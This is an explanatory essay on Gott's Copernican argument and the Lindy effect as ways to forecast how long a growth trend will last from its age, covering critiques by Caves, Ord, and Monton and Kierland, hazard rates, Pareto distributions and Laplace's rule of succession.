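# Predicting how long a trend will last from how long it has lasted: Copernican and Lindy arguments

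## What it means to predict a trend's remaining life from its age

Copernican and Lindy arguments estimate how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. The Copernican argument, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised, assumes that an observer probably sees a thing at an ordinary moment in its life, rather than just after its start or just before its end. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer remaining lifetimes. Writers have applied the two ideas to books, plays, governments and the human species. Forecasters face the same question about growth trends, such as the growth in computing power used to train AI models. They know how many years the trend has held and want to estimate how many more it will last.

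In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls getting the idea at the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations and no reason to think that his visit fell at a special point in the Wall's history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of that history. From this he calculated, and told a friend, that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

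The physicist Carlton Caves, a severe critic of the argument, gives the rule behind this forecast in its most compact form. As Caves (2000), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, writes it, the chance that a thing lasts at least Y times its present age again is 1/(1+Y). If *a* stands for the age at the time of the forecast, then

P(remaining lifetime ≥ Y × *a*) = 1/(1 + Y)

When Y = 1, a thing has a one-half chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The 50% interval for its remaining life leaves out a quarter of the probability at each end. The formula gives 3/4 at Y = 1/3 and 1/4 at Y = 3, so this interval runs from a third of the age to three times the age. The 95% interval leaves out one fortieth at each end, so it runs from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age. For the Wall in 1969, that is about two and a half months to 312 years.

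That is a very wide range, and the success of the narrower one is weak evidence for the rule, because a 50% interval should miss half the time. The rule gave the Wall a 29% chance of standing for 20 more years or longer, so the outcome was unremarkable. Gott also published the method only in 1993, intrigued that it had seemed to work. If the Wall had come down in 1970, he might never have published the prediction.

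### Where the name Lindy comes from

Albert Goldman's 1964 article "Lindy's Law", in *The New Republic*, described a theory held by comedians who met to talk shop at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. They thought a great deal of past exposure was a bad sign for a comedian's future career, because a comedian has a fixed stock of material. One who takes on a weekly television show will use it up and may not outlast the first season, while one who sticks to specials and guest appearances can keep working into old age.

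The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name for something close to the reverse in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that however long a person's collected works are so far, they will on average continue for an equal additional amount, and that when they stop, they break off at "precisely half" of their promise. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage and adds, in a footnote to *The Lindy Effect* (2023), that Goldman and the regulars at the deli may not have been describing the same principle as Mandelbrot. The doubt seems well founded, because the two laws would give opposite forecasts for a comedian with years of weekly television behind him.

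Nassim Taleb gave the effect its current name and much of its fame in *Antifragile* (2012). Mandelbrot's version concerned the output of a person, who must eventually die. Taleb extended it to things he counted as "nonperishable", meaning those without a natural upper limit on their lifetime, such as technologies and ideas. His standard example, repeated in *The Surprising Truth* (Taleb 2012), is a book that has been in print for 40 years. He expects it to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, he then expects another 50.

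The story of the principle's origin has changed along with the principle. In a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) said that unemployed actors at Lindy's discovered it when they noticed that a play that had run for 200 days could be expected to run for 200 more. Goldman reported no such observation, so the name isn't evidence that show business discovered the effect by experience.

### Survival, hazard, and two kinds of average

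Two functions make these claims precise. The survival function gives the probability that a trend lasts longer than a given time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the trend ends now, given that it has survived so far. Either function determines the other, but the hazard rate shows more clearly how age affects a forecast.

By Taleb's reading of the insurers' tables, a 40-year-old man will live 44 more years on average, and a little more than 43 when he turns 41. A caesium-137 atom of the same age has a mean remaining life of 43.5 years, based on the half-life of 30.17 years given in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Radionuclide Basics*. Under Taleb's rule, a 40-year-old book should last another 40 years.

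| | Mean years remaining at age 40 | Mean years remaining at age 50 | Hazard rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 44 | a little over 34 | rises with age |
| Caesium-137 atom | 43.5 | 43.5 | constant, about 2.3% a year |
| Book (Taleb's rule) | 40 | 50 | falls, from 5% a year to 4% |

At age 40, a man, a book and an atom can have similar expected remaining lives. Ten years later, the man's has fallen by most of a decade, the book's has risen by a decade, and the atom's is unchanged. A nucleus does not "age", as Michigan State University's *Radioactivity, Nuclear Physics and its Medical Applications* puts it, and it has the same 50% chance of decaying in every half-life it enters. In *The Lindy effect*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2012) assigns a rising hazard to people, a constant one to atoms and a falling one to technologies. The hazard for books may fall because less durable titles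 go out of print early, even if no individual book becomes more durable with age.

The table uses the mean, and for lifetimes like the book's, the choice between mean and median matters a good deal. The median is the length that half of all remaining lifetimes exceed. The mean is the ordinary average, and a few very long lifetimes can pull it far above the median. Even for the atom, the median is 30 years and the mean is 43.5.

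Taleb's "another 40 years" is the mean remaining life of a 40-year-old book. Taleb (2011) derives it in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy* from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of survival falls as a power of time, and sets the exponent, alpha, at 2. The book then has a chance of (40/80)², or one in four, of reaching 80, and its median remaining life is under 17 years. Gott's rule corresponds to an alpha of 1, which gives the same book an even chance of reaching 80, a median remaining life of 40 years and an infinite mean. Ord points out that the mean and the median cannot both always equal the age, so anyone who holds that things last "as long again" has to say which one they are using. Under a Pareto distribution, a trend that has held for ten years has a 50% chance of lasting ten more if its median remaining life equals its age, and a 25% chance if its mean does.

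### What counts as a trend, and as its end

The end of a trend is harder to date than the fall of a wall. Here, a trend is a steady growth rate, meaning that a quantity multiplies by about the same factor every year. This makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. A trend ends with a trend break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. One odd year followed by a return to the old line does not count.

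When a growth trend breaks, growth can either speed up or slow down. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for eight years. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 16. If growth immediately slowed to a doubling every two years, the factor would be 4, and if it sped up to a doubling every six months, the factor would be 256. Gott's rule gives only a probability that the old growth rate will continue, not the direction in which it will change, so predicting that a trend will probably break within a decade does not mean predicting stagnation.

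The age of a trend also depends on how strictly one defines it. A quantity might have grown at close to 40% a year for the past ten years, and at between 25% and 55% a year for the past sixty. Under the strict definition, the trend is ten years old, and Gott's 50% interval for its remaining lifetime is 3⅓ to 30 years. Under the loose definition, it is sixty years old, and the interval is 20 to 180 years. The two forecasts are compatible, because the strict trend can break while the loose one continues, but someone who applies the loose trend's interval to the strict trend will be badly overconfident about how long it will last.

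Taleb holds that the Lindy effect applies however one defines a technology, so a "box on wheels" and a red convertible each have a life expectancy proportional to their own age. Ord disagrees, using radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. Taken together, isotopes show the Lindy effect, because an atom that has lasted a long time is probably of a long-lived kind, but no single isotope shows it. Similarly, even if age predicts remaining life across many different trends, it may not do so within one narrow class of them.

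### Staying in use and improving at a steady rate

Taleb's subject is whether a technology stays in use, which is separate from whether it keeps improving at the same rate. Printed books have been in use for centuries without improving exponentially in any obvious respect, and a technology that stops improving can still stay in use for a very long time. Technologies may be unusually hard to eliminate. In the discussion under Cook's post, one commenter remarked that they hardly ever disappear and mostly just decline in use. Another said that the maintainers of the C++ programming language had been unable to remove a feature because people still relied on it.

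Habit and sunk investment can keep an old technology going with little further effort, but they don't sustain a growth rate. A quantity that doubles every year has to add as much in the coming year as it has accumulated in its entire history, and twice that the year after. If each addition takes money, labour or materials, the trend may need more of them as it ages, and its hazard rate could rise too. The hazard rate could also fall with age, because some trends may have sturdier causes than others, and trends that have lasted for decades would tend to be the ones with sturdier causes. We need evidence about growth rates, rather than the lifetimes of books and plays, to tell which tendency is stronger.

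### The rival method

The obvious alternative to reasoning from age is to work out what drives the trend and what will stop it. For a growth trend, that means listing the inputs that have been rising, estimating how long each can keep rising at the same pace, and looking for physical or economic limits. Caves thinks Gott's rule treats gathering and weighing information about a phenomenon as irrelevant and replaces this work with a single statistical formula.

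The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland consider this reading uncharitable. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, they point out that Gott reserves the rule for cases where nobody has other information about how long the thing will last. They defend the rule in those cases by imagining a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two, one that has been shooting for ten minutes and one that has been shooting for years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped within a few minutes, but would be amazed if the second did. Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, says that a person without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland answer that data are not always easy to get, and that one may still need an estimate in the meantime.

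Taleb and Cook both concede that age is not the only evidence that matters. Taleb would not apply the ordinary insurance table to a 40-year-old with terminal pancreatic cancer, and Cook says the calculation has to include evidence of a technology's decline.

How much the extra information is worth depends on the case. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, works out three 95% ranges for Bill Clinton's remaining time as US president as of 27 May 1993, his 127th day in office:

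| Basis of the forecast | 95% range for days remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Age alone (Gott's rule) | 3 to 4,953 |
| Time in office of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional rules, with the odds of re-election, death and removal | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left office 2,795 days later, which falls within all three ranges. The second range draws on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and is only modestly better than the first. The third uses the mechanism that ends presidencies, and its upper limit is practically the day a second term ends. Gott made this calculation after the outcome was known, but the two-term limit was already public knowledge in 1993.

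The Berlin Wall had no scheduled end date. An analyst using the rival method in 1969 would have had to foresee two decades of politics in the Soviet bloc, and Gott says the Wall's fall was unexpected.

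## Gott's argument from a randomly timed observation

The Berlin Wall forecast depends on the timing of Gott's visit, which he treated as random because he hadn't gone to Berlin to watch the Wall go up or come down. He would not use the rule at a friend's wedding, where guests come to see the marriage begin. But he told readers of *New Scientist* that they could apply it to their current relationship, employer or country on the day the magazine arrived, because the issue's date is unrelated to the history of any of these.

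### From a random moment to the rule

Let T be the whole lifetime and *a* the age at the moment of observation. If that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, it has a one-tenth chance of falling in the first tenth and a one-quarter chance of falling in the first quarter. For any fraction X between 0 and 1,

P(*a* ≤ XT) = X

When *a* is at most XT, T is at least *a*/X, so the remaining lifetime, T − *a*, is at least (1/X − 1) × *a*. These are two descriptions of the same event, so both have probability X. Writing Y for 1/X − 1 makes X equal to 1/(1 + Y), and the result is Gott's rule:

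P(T − *a* ≥ Y × *a*) = 1/(1 + Y)

For example, an observer has a one-in-four chance of arriving in the first quarter of a thing's life. In that case, its future is at least three times as long as its past.

The derivation works for every value of T and uses no information about walls, not even an estimate of how long they usually last. This generality makes the rule attractive, but in a second paper on the subject, published in 2008, Caves calls it a "dead give-away" that the argument has no predictive power.

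### A lifetime known in advance

Caves tries the rule on a case in which T is known exactly. A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas 30 minutes after it starts. He wakes to find that it has been running for 20 minutes, so he has ten minutes left. Gott's rule, however, gives him an even chance of surviving for at least another 20 minutes, and a 95% interval from 31 seconds to 13 hours.

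The rule still does what it promises if the prisoner is equally likely to wake at any point in the half hour:

| Timer reading (minutes) | Minutes left | Rule's median forecast | Rule's 50% interval | Does the interval contain the truth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 1 to 9 | no |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 3⅓ to 30 | yes |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 to 45 | yes |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 6⅔ to 60 | yes |
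| 27 | 3 | 27 | 9 to 81 | no |

The 50% interval contains the true value whenever the timer reads between 7½ and 22½ minutes, which is half of the possible waking moments. The 95% interval is right for 95% of them. The rule is therefore perfectly calibrated here, meaning that each interval is right as often as its stated confidence level implies.

The median forecast is also less accurate for the prisoner than a guess that ignores the timer. The forecast rises by one minute with each minute that passes, even though he then has one minute less to live. Averaged over all the moments at which he might wake, it is wrong by 15 minutes. If he always guessed 15 minutes, he would be wrong by only 7½ minutes on average, and if he subtracted the timer's reading from 30, he would always be right.

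Ord shows that the same thing happens with any set of lifetimes. Suppose that in every year of every person's life, someone estimates that the person will live as long again as they already have. Half of these estimates will be too low and half too high, even though older adults have less time left than younger ones. But this means estimating one more year for a one-year-old and ninety more for a ninety-year-old. The median remaining lifetime at each age, taken from the survival function, is just as well calibrated and has the smallest possible average error. The two estimates agree at every age only if the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age. Calibration over all moments is therefore only a weak reason to trust a forecast about one thing of a particular age.

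### The Bayesian version

In 1994 *Nature* published a letter from P. Buch, who objected that the total lifetime, T, is unknown. A forecaster therefore needs a prior probability distribution for T, to update on learning the age. Buch worked out that Gott's rule follows if the prior is proportional to 1/T. This is the Jeffreys prior, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100.

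Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation for each possible lifetime. If a thing lasts 20 years and the observer arrives at random, any given year of its life has a 1/20 chance of being the year of the visit. If it lasts 200 years, the chance is 1/200. The likelihood is therefore 1/T for lifetimes longer than the observed age, and zero for shorter ones. The posterior, meaning the updated probabilities, is

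posterior ∝ (1/T) × (1/T) = 1/T², for T ≥ *a*

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the posterior density is *a*/T². The probability that T exceeds (1 + Y) × *a* is therefore 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule again.

Gott illustrates this with a problem that Jeffreys posed. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram he sees, number 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? With a prior proportional to 1/n for a total of n trams, and a likelihood of 1/n for seeing number 100 among them, there is an even chance of at least 200 trams and a one-in-ten chance of at least 1,000.

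Buch intended the calculation as a criticism. The 1/T prior has an infinite total, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution. Gott replied that the posterior is a proper distribution and that this is enough. Caves agrees with him on that point, as do Monton and Kierland.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a better argument for the prior, which Monton and Kierland explain with their geysers. Suppose the visitor has misread a stopwatch, and a geyser has been shooting for ten years rather than ten minutes. Someone who knows nothing about geysers should keep the numbers in the forecast and change only the unit. Jaynes proved that forecasts that don't depend on the unit or the date of arrival require the 1/T prior.

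Monton and Roush (2001) had earlier argued, in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, that certain versions of the reasoning conflict with Bayesian updating. In the 2006 paper, Monton and Kierland show that this version doesn't. For a geyser that has been shooting for ten minutes, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of reaching 20 minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, Bayesian updating changes its chance of reaching 40 to 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. Applying the rule afresh at 20 minutes gives the same answer.

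### Caves's objection

Caves accepts that Gott's rule follows from observing a thing at a random moment, but only if the observer doesn't know the thing's age. To see why, suppose that two trends start every year, one that will last 10 years and one that will last 40. At any given time, 10 short trends and 40 long ones are in progress.

| Age of trend (years) | Trends in progress | Number in the first half of their lives | Share |
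| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All ages | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Gott's rule gives every trend a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. This is correct for the population as a whole and for trends aged between 5 and 10 years. But a 15-year-old trend is certain to last another 15 years, and a 30-year-old trend is certain not to last another 30.

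Caves plots such a population with age on the horizontal axis and remaining lifetime on the vertical axis. Things with the same total lifetime lie along a diagonal, because their ages and remaining lifetimes add up to the same number. Here the ten short trends lie on one diagonal and the forty long ones on another. Things that started at random times are spread evenly along each diagonal, so half the things on each diagonal are in the first half of their lives. This is true for any mixture of lifetimes, which is why Gott did not need a prior.

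Things of the same age lie on a vertical line. A forecaster who knows the age is dealing with one vertical line, and the proportions there depend entirely on how common each lifetime is. If S is the survival function, then

P(T − *a* ≥ Y × *a*, given age *a*) = S((1 + Y) × *a*) / S(*a*)

The forecaster takes the prior, removes lifetimes shorter than the current age, and scales up the remaining probabilities. The random moment no longer affects the forecast. Caves says that Gott's reasoning at the Wall would have been impeccable if he hadn't known when it went up. But Gott knew he was there eight years after its construction, which made it a special time. His forecast should have been whatever he already believed about the lifetime of such a wall, with lifetimes under eight years removed.

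The Bayesian version does use the age, but Caves finds that it leaves out a factor of T. In the invented population, short and long trends start in equal numbers, but the long ones last four times as long, so anyone who comes across a trend in progress is four times as likely to find a long one as a short one. Discovering that a trend is in progress therefore multiplies the prior by T. Learning its age then multiplies it by 1/T, and the two factors cancel.

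For a four-year-old trend, the odds that it is the short kind rather than the long kind start at 1:1. They become 1:4 when the observer finds the trend in progress and return to 1:1 when the observer learns its age. These final odds match the population, which contains five trends of each kind under five years old. The calculation that Buch proposed and Gott endorsed omits the update for finding the trend in progress and would give odds of 4:1 in favour of the short kind.

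Because the factors cancel, the posterior is the prior with the excluded lifetimes removed. A posterior of 1/T² therefore requires a prior of 1/T². Under that prior, the yearly hazard rate is one divided by the age, so it is 1/8 for an eight-year-old wall and 1/80 for an eighty-year-old one. Caves says that a person needs a reason to hold this prior, and that arriving at a random moment doesn't provide one.

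The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, notes that in 1997 he had published both the objection that Gott ignores the prior and the objection that Gott ignores the better odds of encountering long-lived things. Bostrom adds that for Gott's use of the random moment to be legitimate, the observer must have had no chance of looking before the thing began or after it ended. A tourist doesn't meet this condition, because they could have visited Berlin in 1950 or 2000, when there was no Wall.

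### The replies

Gott responds to the missing factor by returning to the tram problem. People are more likely to come from large towns than small ones, so a traveller's hometown is probably larger than a town picked at random. This adjustment corresponds to Caves's factor of T. Gott accepts it for someone who has data on town sizes. But he says someone who doesn't know even the typical size should treat every order of magnitude for it as equally likely. The prior for the hometown is then 1/n, the same as for a random town, so the answer is unchanged. Gott explains that he uses the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there is none.

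This works for hometowns because everyone has one, so having one is no evidence about how large towns usually are. But with walls and trends, Gott's calculation leaves out the evidence that comes from finding one at all. If they typically lasted only a short time, a visitor would often find none, so finding one is some evidence that they typically last longer.

Monton and Kierland answer both Caves and the physicist Ken Olum, who made a related argument about humanity. Olum (2000) argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that a person is much more likely to exist at all if the human race is long-lived. Monton and Kierland reply that the prior can describe the things that exist now, rather than all the things that ever exist. Such a prior already accounts for long-lived things being easier to find, so no factor is missing.

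Monton and Kierland are right about the algebra, and Caves's 2008 paper contains the same result. If the prior for everything that ever exists is 1/T², multiplying by T gives 1/T for the things now in progress. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about which population an ignorant observer should treat as having no preferred time scale. Monton and Kierland concede that rationality doesn't settle this, and find it reasonable to choose the things that exist now. That choice is defensible, but the forecast then comes from the choice of prior, which is Caves's main point.

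Their other replies dispute the cancellation. Caves assumes that things start at a steady rate and that an observer is equally likely to meet a thing at any stage of its life, but either assumption could be false. If every geyser that will ever exist were shooting now, for instance, long-lived ones would be no more likely to be found than short-lived ones, and the factor of T would disappear. Age would then do more than rule out short lifetimes. But to work out how much more, the forecaster would need to know when things start and when people notice them, which a visitor who knows nothing about geysers doesn't know.

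Monton and Kierland also describe Caves as holding that age gives no information about future duration, but his formula doesn't imply this. Ruling out lifetimes shorter than the current age can raise the expected remaining lifetime, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the prior. Monton and Kierland's central claim, that older things can often be expected to last longer, is therefore compatible with his analysis. They accept that some things, including people past infancy, have less time left on average the older they are.

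Gott has sometimes defended the rule on grounds that Caves accepts. When Caves offered to bet against him on the survival of six old dogs, Gott told Physics World, in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the whole group. Caves agrees, because a random pick ignores age, but he objects that Gott's published forecasts are about individual things of known age.

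### When no time scale can be identified

Both sides can accept the rule for a thing with no identifiable time scale. Caves calls it the best bet available in that case, and Monton and Kierland recommend something close to it when there is little information about longevity. Ord stresses that this condition is demanding, because Gott's Bayesian argument depends on knowing "exactly nothing" beyond the age, and any further fact about similar things will generally change the answer.

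Gott's best-known application of the argument is to the human species, which suits it because nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. His *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) gives humanity a total lifetime of 0.2 to 8 million years with 95% confidence.

Caves thinks that nearly all of Gott's other examples have obvious time scales. The management of an institution and the loyalty of its supporters turn over within a generation or a human lifetime, and erosion limits how long a wall can stand. To show how much this can matter, Caves takes the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, and compares Gott's rule with two models that include a 60-year time scale:

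| | Chance of publishing for more than 123 more years | Chance of publishing for more than 492 more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gott's rule | 50% | 20% |
| Hazard falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule | 31% | 3% |
| Constant hazard of 1/60 a year | 13% | 0.03% |

He doesn't defend the particular numbers, but uses the models to show that a time scale mainly affects the chances of very long survival. The middle row shows that this can happen even if long survival is a good sign. Gott's 95% interval for *Nature* ran from about 3 to 4,800 years, and a successful prediction over so wide a range doesn't test those chances.

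Monton and Kierland similarly concede that Jaynes's justification for the prior, which they call a beautiful result, doesn't typically apply in practice. A forecaster might reasonably give the same numbers for geysers timed in minutes and geysers timed in years, but not for one that has been erupting for billions of years, because the Sun has a finite life and so, presumably, do geysers on Earth.

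A growth trend has its own time scale, the time the quantity takes to double. At 40% a year, this is about two years. If such a trend is ten years old, Gott's rule gives it a 2.5% chance of lasting at least 390 more years, during which the quantity would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁷, millions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. For anything made of matter, the true chance is practically zero. The rule also gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting at least ten more years, and there is less reason to doubt this, since ten years of growth would multiply the quantity by only 29. Whether that much growth is plausible depends on what is growing and how much of its inputs remain, which can't be determined from the trend's age.

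### Who looks at a trend, and when

Gott could call his visit random because the timing of his holiday had no connection with the Wall's history. People seldom look at a trend at a random time. They usually look because it has grown fast for long enough to stand out, so the trend's history influences when they observe it.

Suppose nobody plots a trend until it has lasted five years. A randomly timed observation then falls in the part of the trend's life after year five, so Gott's derivation applies to the time since year five. For a ten-year-old trend, the median prediction is five more years instead of ten.

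The correction is larger if attention keeps growing. Gott's argument about the human species faces a similar difficulty, because population growth puts most people late in the history so far. Bostrom says that the argument should therefore measure time in human births instead of years. The equivalent for a chart is to count views. If the number of people looking doubles every two years while the trend lasts, about half of all views occur in its last two years. A person who reasoned as a typical viewer would then give the trend roughly even odds of ending within two years, whether it was ten years old or forty. Caves's objection applies to this forecast as much as to Gott's, since both are statements about all viewers pooled. But the example shows that the assumption of a typical observer doesn't by itself favour "as long again", and that the answer depends on how attention changes over a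 trend's life.

People can also start watching something early in its life. In another of Monton and Kierland's stories, a tour bus takes visitors to watch a geyser start, and leaves a few minutes later. The visitors shouldn't conclude that the geyser will stop soon because it started recently, since they would have seen its first few minutes however long it was going to last. An analyst who begins to follow a technology at its launch is in the same position, and for the first few years Gott's rule will tend to forecast too short a life.

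Reviewing every trend in a database on a fixed date comes closer to observing them at a random moment. Attention then no longer influences the date, though it still influences which trends are in the database. The timing of when trends start also remains a problem, as it does for labour economists who estimate how long unemployment lasts from how long the currently unemployed have been out of work. According to Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), such estimates need assumptions about how many new spells begin in each period. If more trends start each decade than in the one before, young trends will be over-represented on any date, more than half of the trends in progress will be in the first half of their lives, and a prediction of "as long again" will be too short more often than not. To find out which of these biases is larger, a researcher would need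 the start and end dates of a full set of trends, including those that ended before anyone considered plotting them.

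## The Lindy effect and declining hazard rates

Gott's rule holds only if a trend's hazard rate is one divided by its age, and Caves wanted a reason to expect that rate. The Lindy effect could provide one, but hazard rates can fall at different speeds and for different reasons. Depending on the mechanism, a seven-year-old trend might have a 40% or an 80% chance of lasting four more years.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

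Ord distinguishes a broad Lindy effect, in which the expected remaining lifetime rises with age, from a narrow one, in which it equals the age. Any steadily falling hazard rate produces the broad effect, but the narrow effect is a much stronger condition because it fixes the shape of the whole distribution. Taleb's example of the 40-year-old book illustrates the narrow effect, although he officially adopts the broad version in a footnote in *Antifragile*.

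Suppose that the mean remaining lifetime, m, always equals the age. In a short interval dt, a trend with hazard rate h ends with probability h × dt. If it survives, it has a new mean remaining lifetime at the end of the interval. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

m(*a*) = dt + (1 − h × dt) × m(*a* + dt), and therefore h = (1 + m′)/m

Here m′ is the rate at which m increases with age. If m equals *a*, then m′ is 1 and the hazard rate is 2/*a*. A Pareto distribution has a hazard rate of alpha/*a*, so alpha is 2 in this case.

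If the median remaining lifetime equals the age instead, the chance of survival must halve each time the age doubles. The survival function is then proportional to 1/t, which gives an alpha of 1 and a hazard rate of 1/*a*. The mean version gives a hazard rate of 2/*a*, so the two versions are incompatible. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, explored this connection with Pareto distributions. For a mean remaining lifetime of p times the age, alpha is 1 + 1/p. For a median of q times the age, alpha is ln 2/ln(1 + q).

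For a seven-year-old trend, the two versions give quite different chances:

| | 2 more years | 4 more years | 10 more years | Hazard rate at age 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median remaining lifetime equals age (alpha 1) | 78% | 64% | 41% | 14% a year |
| Mean remaining lifetime equals age (alpha 2) | 60% | 40% | 17% | 29% a year |
| Constant hazard, mean remaining lifetime of 7 years | 75% | 56% | 24% | 14% a year |

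The last two rows have the same mean, but the Lindy version gives the trend a lower chance of surviving to each of the three horizons. Its survival chance exceeds the constant-hazard version's only after about 18 more years. A few very long survivors account for much of the Lindy mean, so most trends must end sooner for the two means to match. Calling a trend "Lindy" may therefore weaken the case that it is safe for the next few years.

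When alpha is 1, the survival curve falls as 1/t. The mean is the area under this curve, and it is infinite because each doubling of the time adds about the same area. Ord doesn't think an infinite mean rules the distribution out, since a mean is only a summary and nothing physical has to become infinite. But lifetimes far longer than any on record dominate the mean, so the median is a safer guide. He also advises caution about extreme percentiles, because the Lindy effect may hold only over a limited range of ages.

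### A constant hazard of unknown size

Ord's main result is that a trend can show the Lindy effect without its own hazard rate ever falling. Suppose that a trend has the same hazard rate, k, every year. If the forecaster knows k, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−kt), and the trend's age is irrelevant. But suppose that the forecaster knows only that k is somewhere between 0 and K, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. The chance of surviving to time t is then the average of all these exponential curves:

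S(t) = (1/K) × ∫ e^(−kt) dk, from k = 0 to K, = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

As Kt grows, e^(−Kt) soon becomes negligible, leaving S(t) ≈ 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1. The probability density of lifetimes then falls as 1/T², so someone who considers every possible hazard rate equally likely has one reason to hold the prior that Gott's rule requires.

The approximation becomes good sooner when K is larger. If K is 1 per year, a seven-year-old trend has a 63.7% chance of lasting four more years, almost the same as the 63.6% from Gott's rule. If K is 0.2 per year, the chance is 75%, because the forecaster ruled out higher rates before learning the age. Gott's rule is therefore accurate only when the age is several times 1/K, the mean lifetime of the most fragile trend the forecaster considers possible.

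The forecast improves as a trend ages because survival is evidence against a high hazard rate. A trend with a 2% yearly hazard has an 87% chance of surviving seven years, and one with a 20% hazard has a 25% chance. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, the lower one is about 3.5 times as likely after seven years. If every rate from 0 to 20% was equally likely at the start, the estimated hazard falls from 10% a year to 7.7% at age 7 and 2.5% at age 40. The estimate falls even though the trend's actual hazard stays constant. Ord compares such a trend to a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life.

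A uniform prior on the hazard rate amounts to a strong assumption about lifetimes, though it may look neutral. If K is 1 per year, half of the probability is on trends with a mean lifetime of one to two years, and only a tenth is on those with a mean above ten years. The exponent alpha depends on the prior. If the prior density rises in proportion to k, which makes very long-lasting trends rarer, alpha is 2 and Taleb's version of the effect follows.

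### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same result in the early nineteenth century, using an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Suppose someone draws n balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and all of them are white. With a uniform prior on the fraction of black balls, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. The chance that the next m balls are all white is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is one-half when m is n + 1. The run therefore has an even chance of roughly doubling, although the mixture in the urn never changes.

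Laplace applied his rule of succession to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule assumes there is no reason to favour one frequency over another, and that anyone who knows how the sun works has such a reason.

Another difficulty in applying the rule to calendar time is choosing how long each "draw" lasts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating the decade as one draw gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without one. Treating it as ten yearly draws gives 11/21, or 52%, and the answer approaches 1/2 as the draws become shorter. The answers differ because each choice of unit implies a different prior. Before any data are observed, the probability of a decade without an earthquake is 1/2 with a single ten-year draw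 and 1/11 with ten yearly draws.

As the draws become very short, the chance of no earthquake for t more years after T quiet years approaches 1/(1 + t/T), which is Gott's rule. Sevilla and Erdil also try a prior on the rate proportional to 1/k, which doesn't depend on the unit of time. But if no event has occurred yet, this prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that it implies the trend is certain to last forever. They fix this by adding one "virtual" event to the record, which again gives Gott's rule. They warn that the virtual event makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the forecast will be poor when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

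### Mixtures, strengthening and random walks

Hazard rates can also differ between members of a population, as opposed to the forecaster being uncertain about a single rate. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) combine two groups with constant hazards of 6% and 1% per unit of time. The first group starts as 80% of the population, so the average hazard is initially 5%. As the more fragile members drop out, the average falls to 4.0% after 20 units, 2.2% after 50 and 1.4% after 75. They use this to explain why released convicts reoffend at lower rates the longer they have been out. Some may have reformed and others may be incorrigible, so the average rate can fall without any individual's risk changing.

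Frank Proschan found a real example in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aeroplanes. The pooled times between failures seemed to show a falling failure rate. But Proschan (2000) explains in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* that each plane had a constant rate, which differed from plane to plane. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) gives a similar account of the falling death rate in early life. In its model, each individual carries some number of constant risks. Those with more risks die sooner, so the survivors have fewer on average.

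The forecaster's hazard can fall even if each trend's own hazard rises with age. Ord considers a hazard of k × t^β, where β is known and k is again uniform between 0 and K. The effective survival function then approaches a Pareto tail with an alpha of β + 1. If β is 1, each trend's hazard rises in proportion to its age, but the hazard that a forecaster should assign is 2/*a*, which falls as the age *a* increases. Taleb's rule for books could therefore hold even if every book were steadily losing its appeal, provided that some lost it much more slowly than others.

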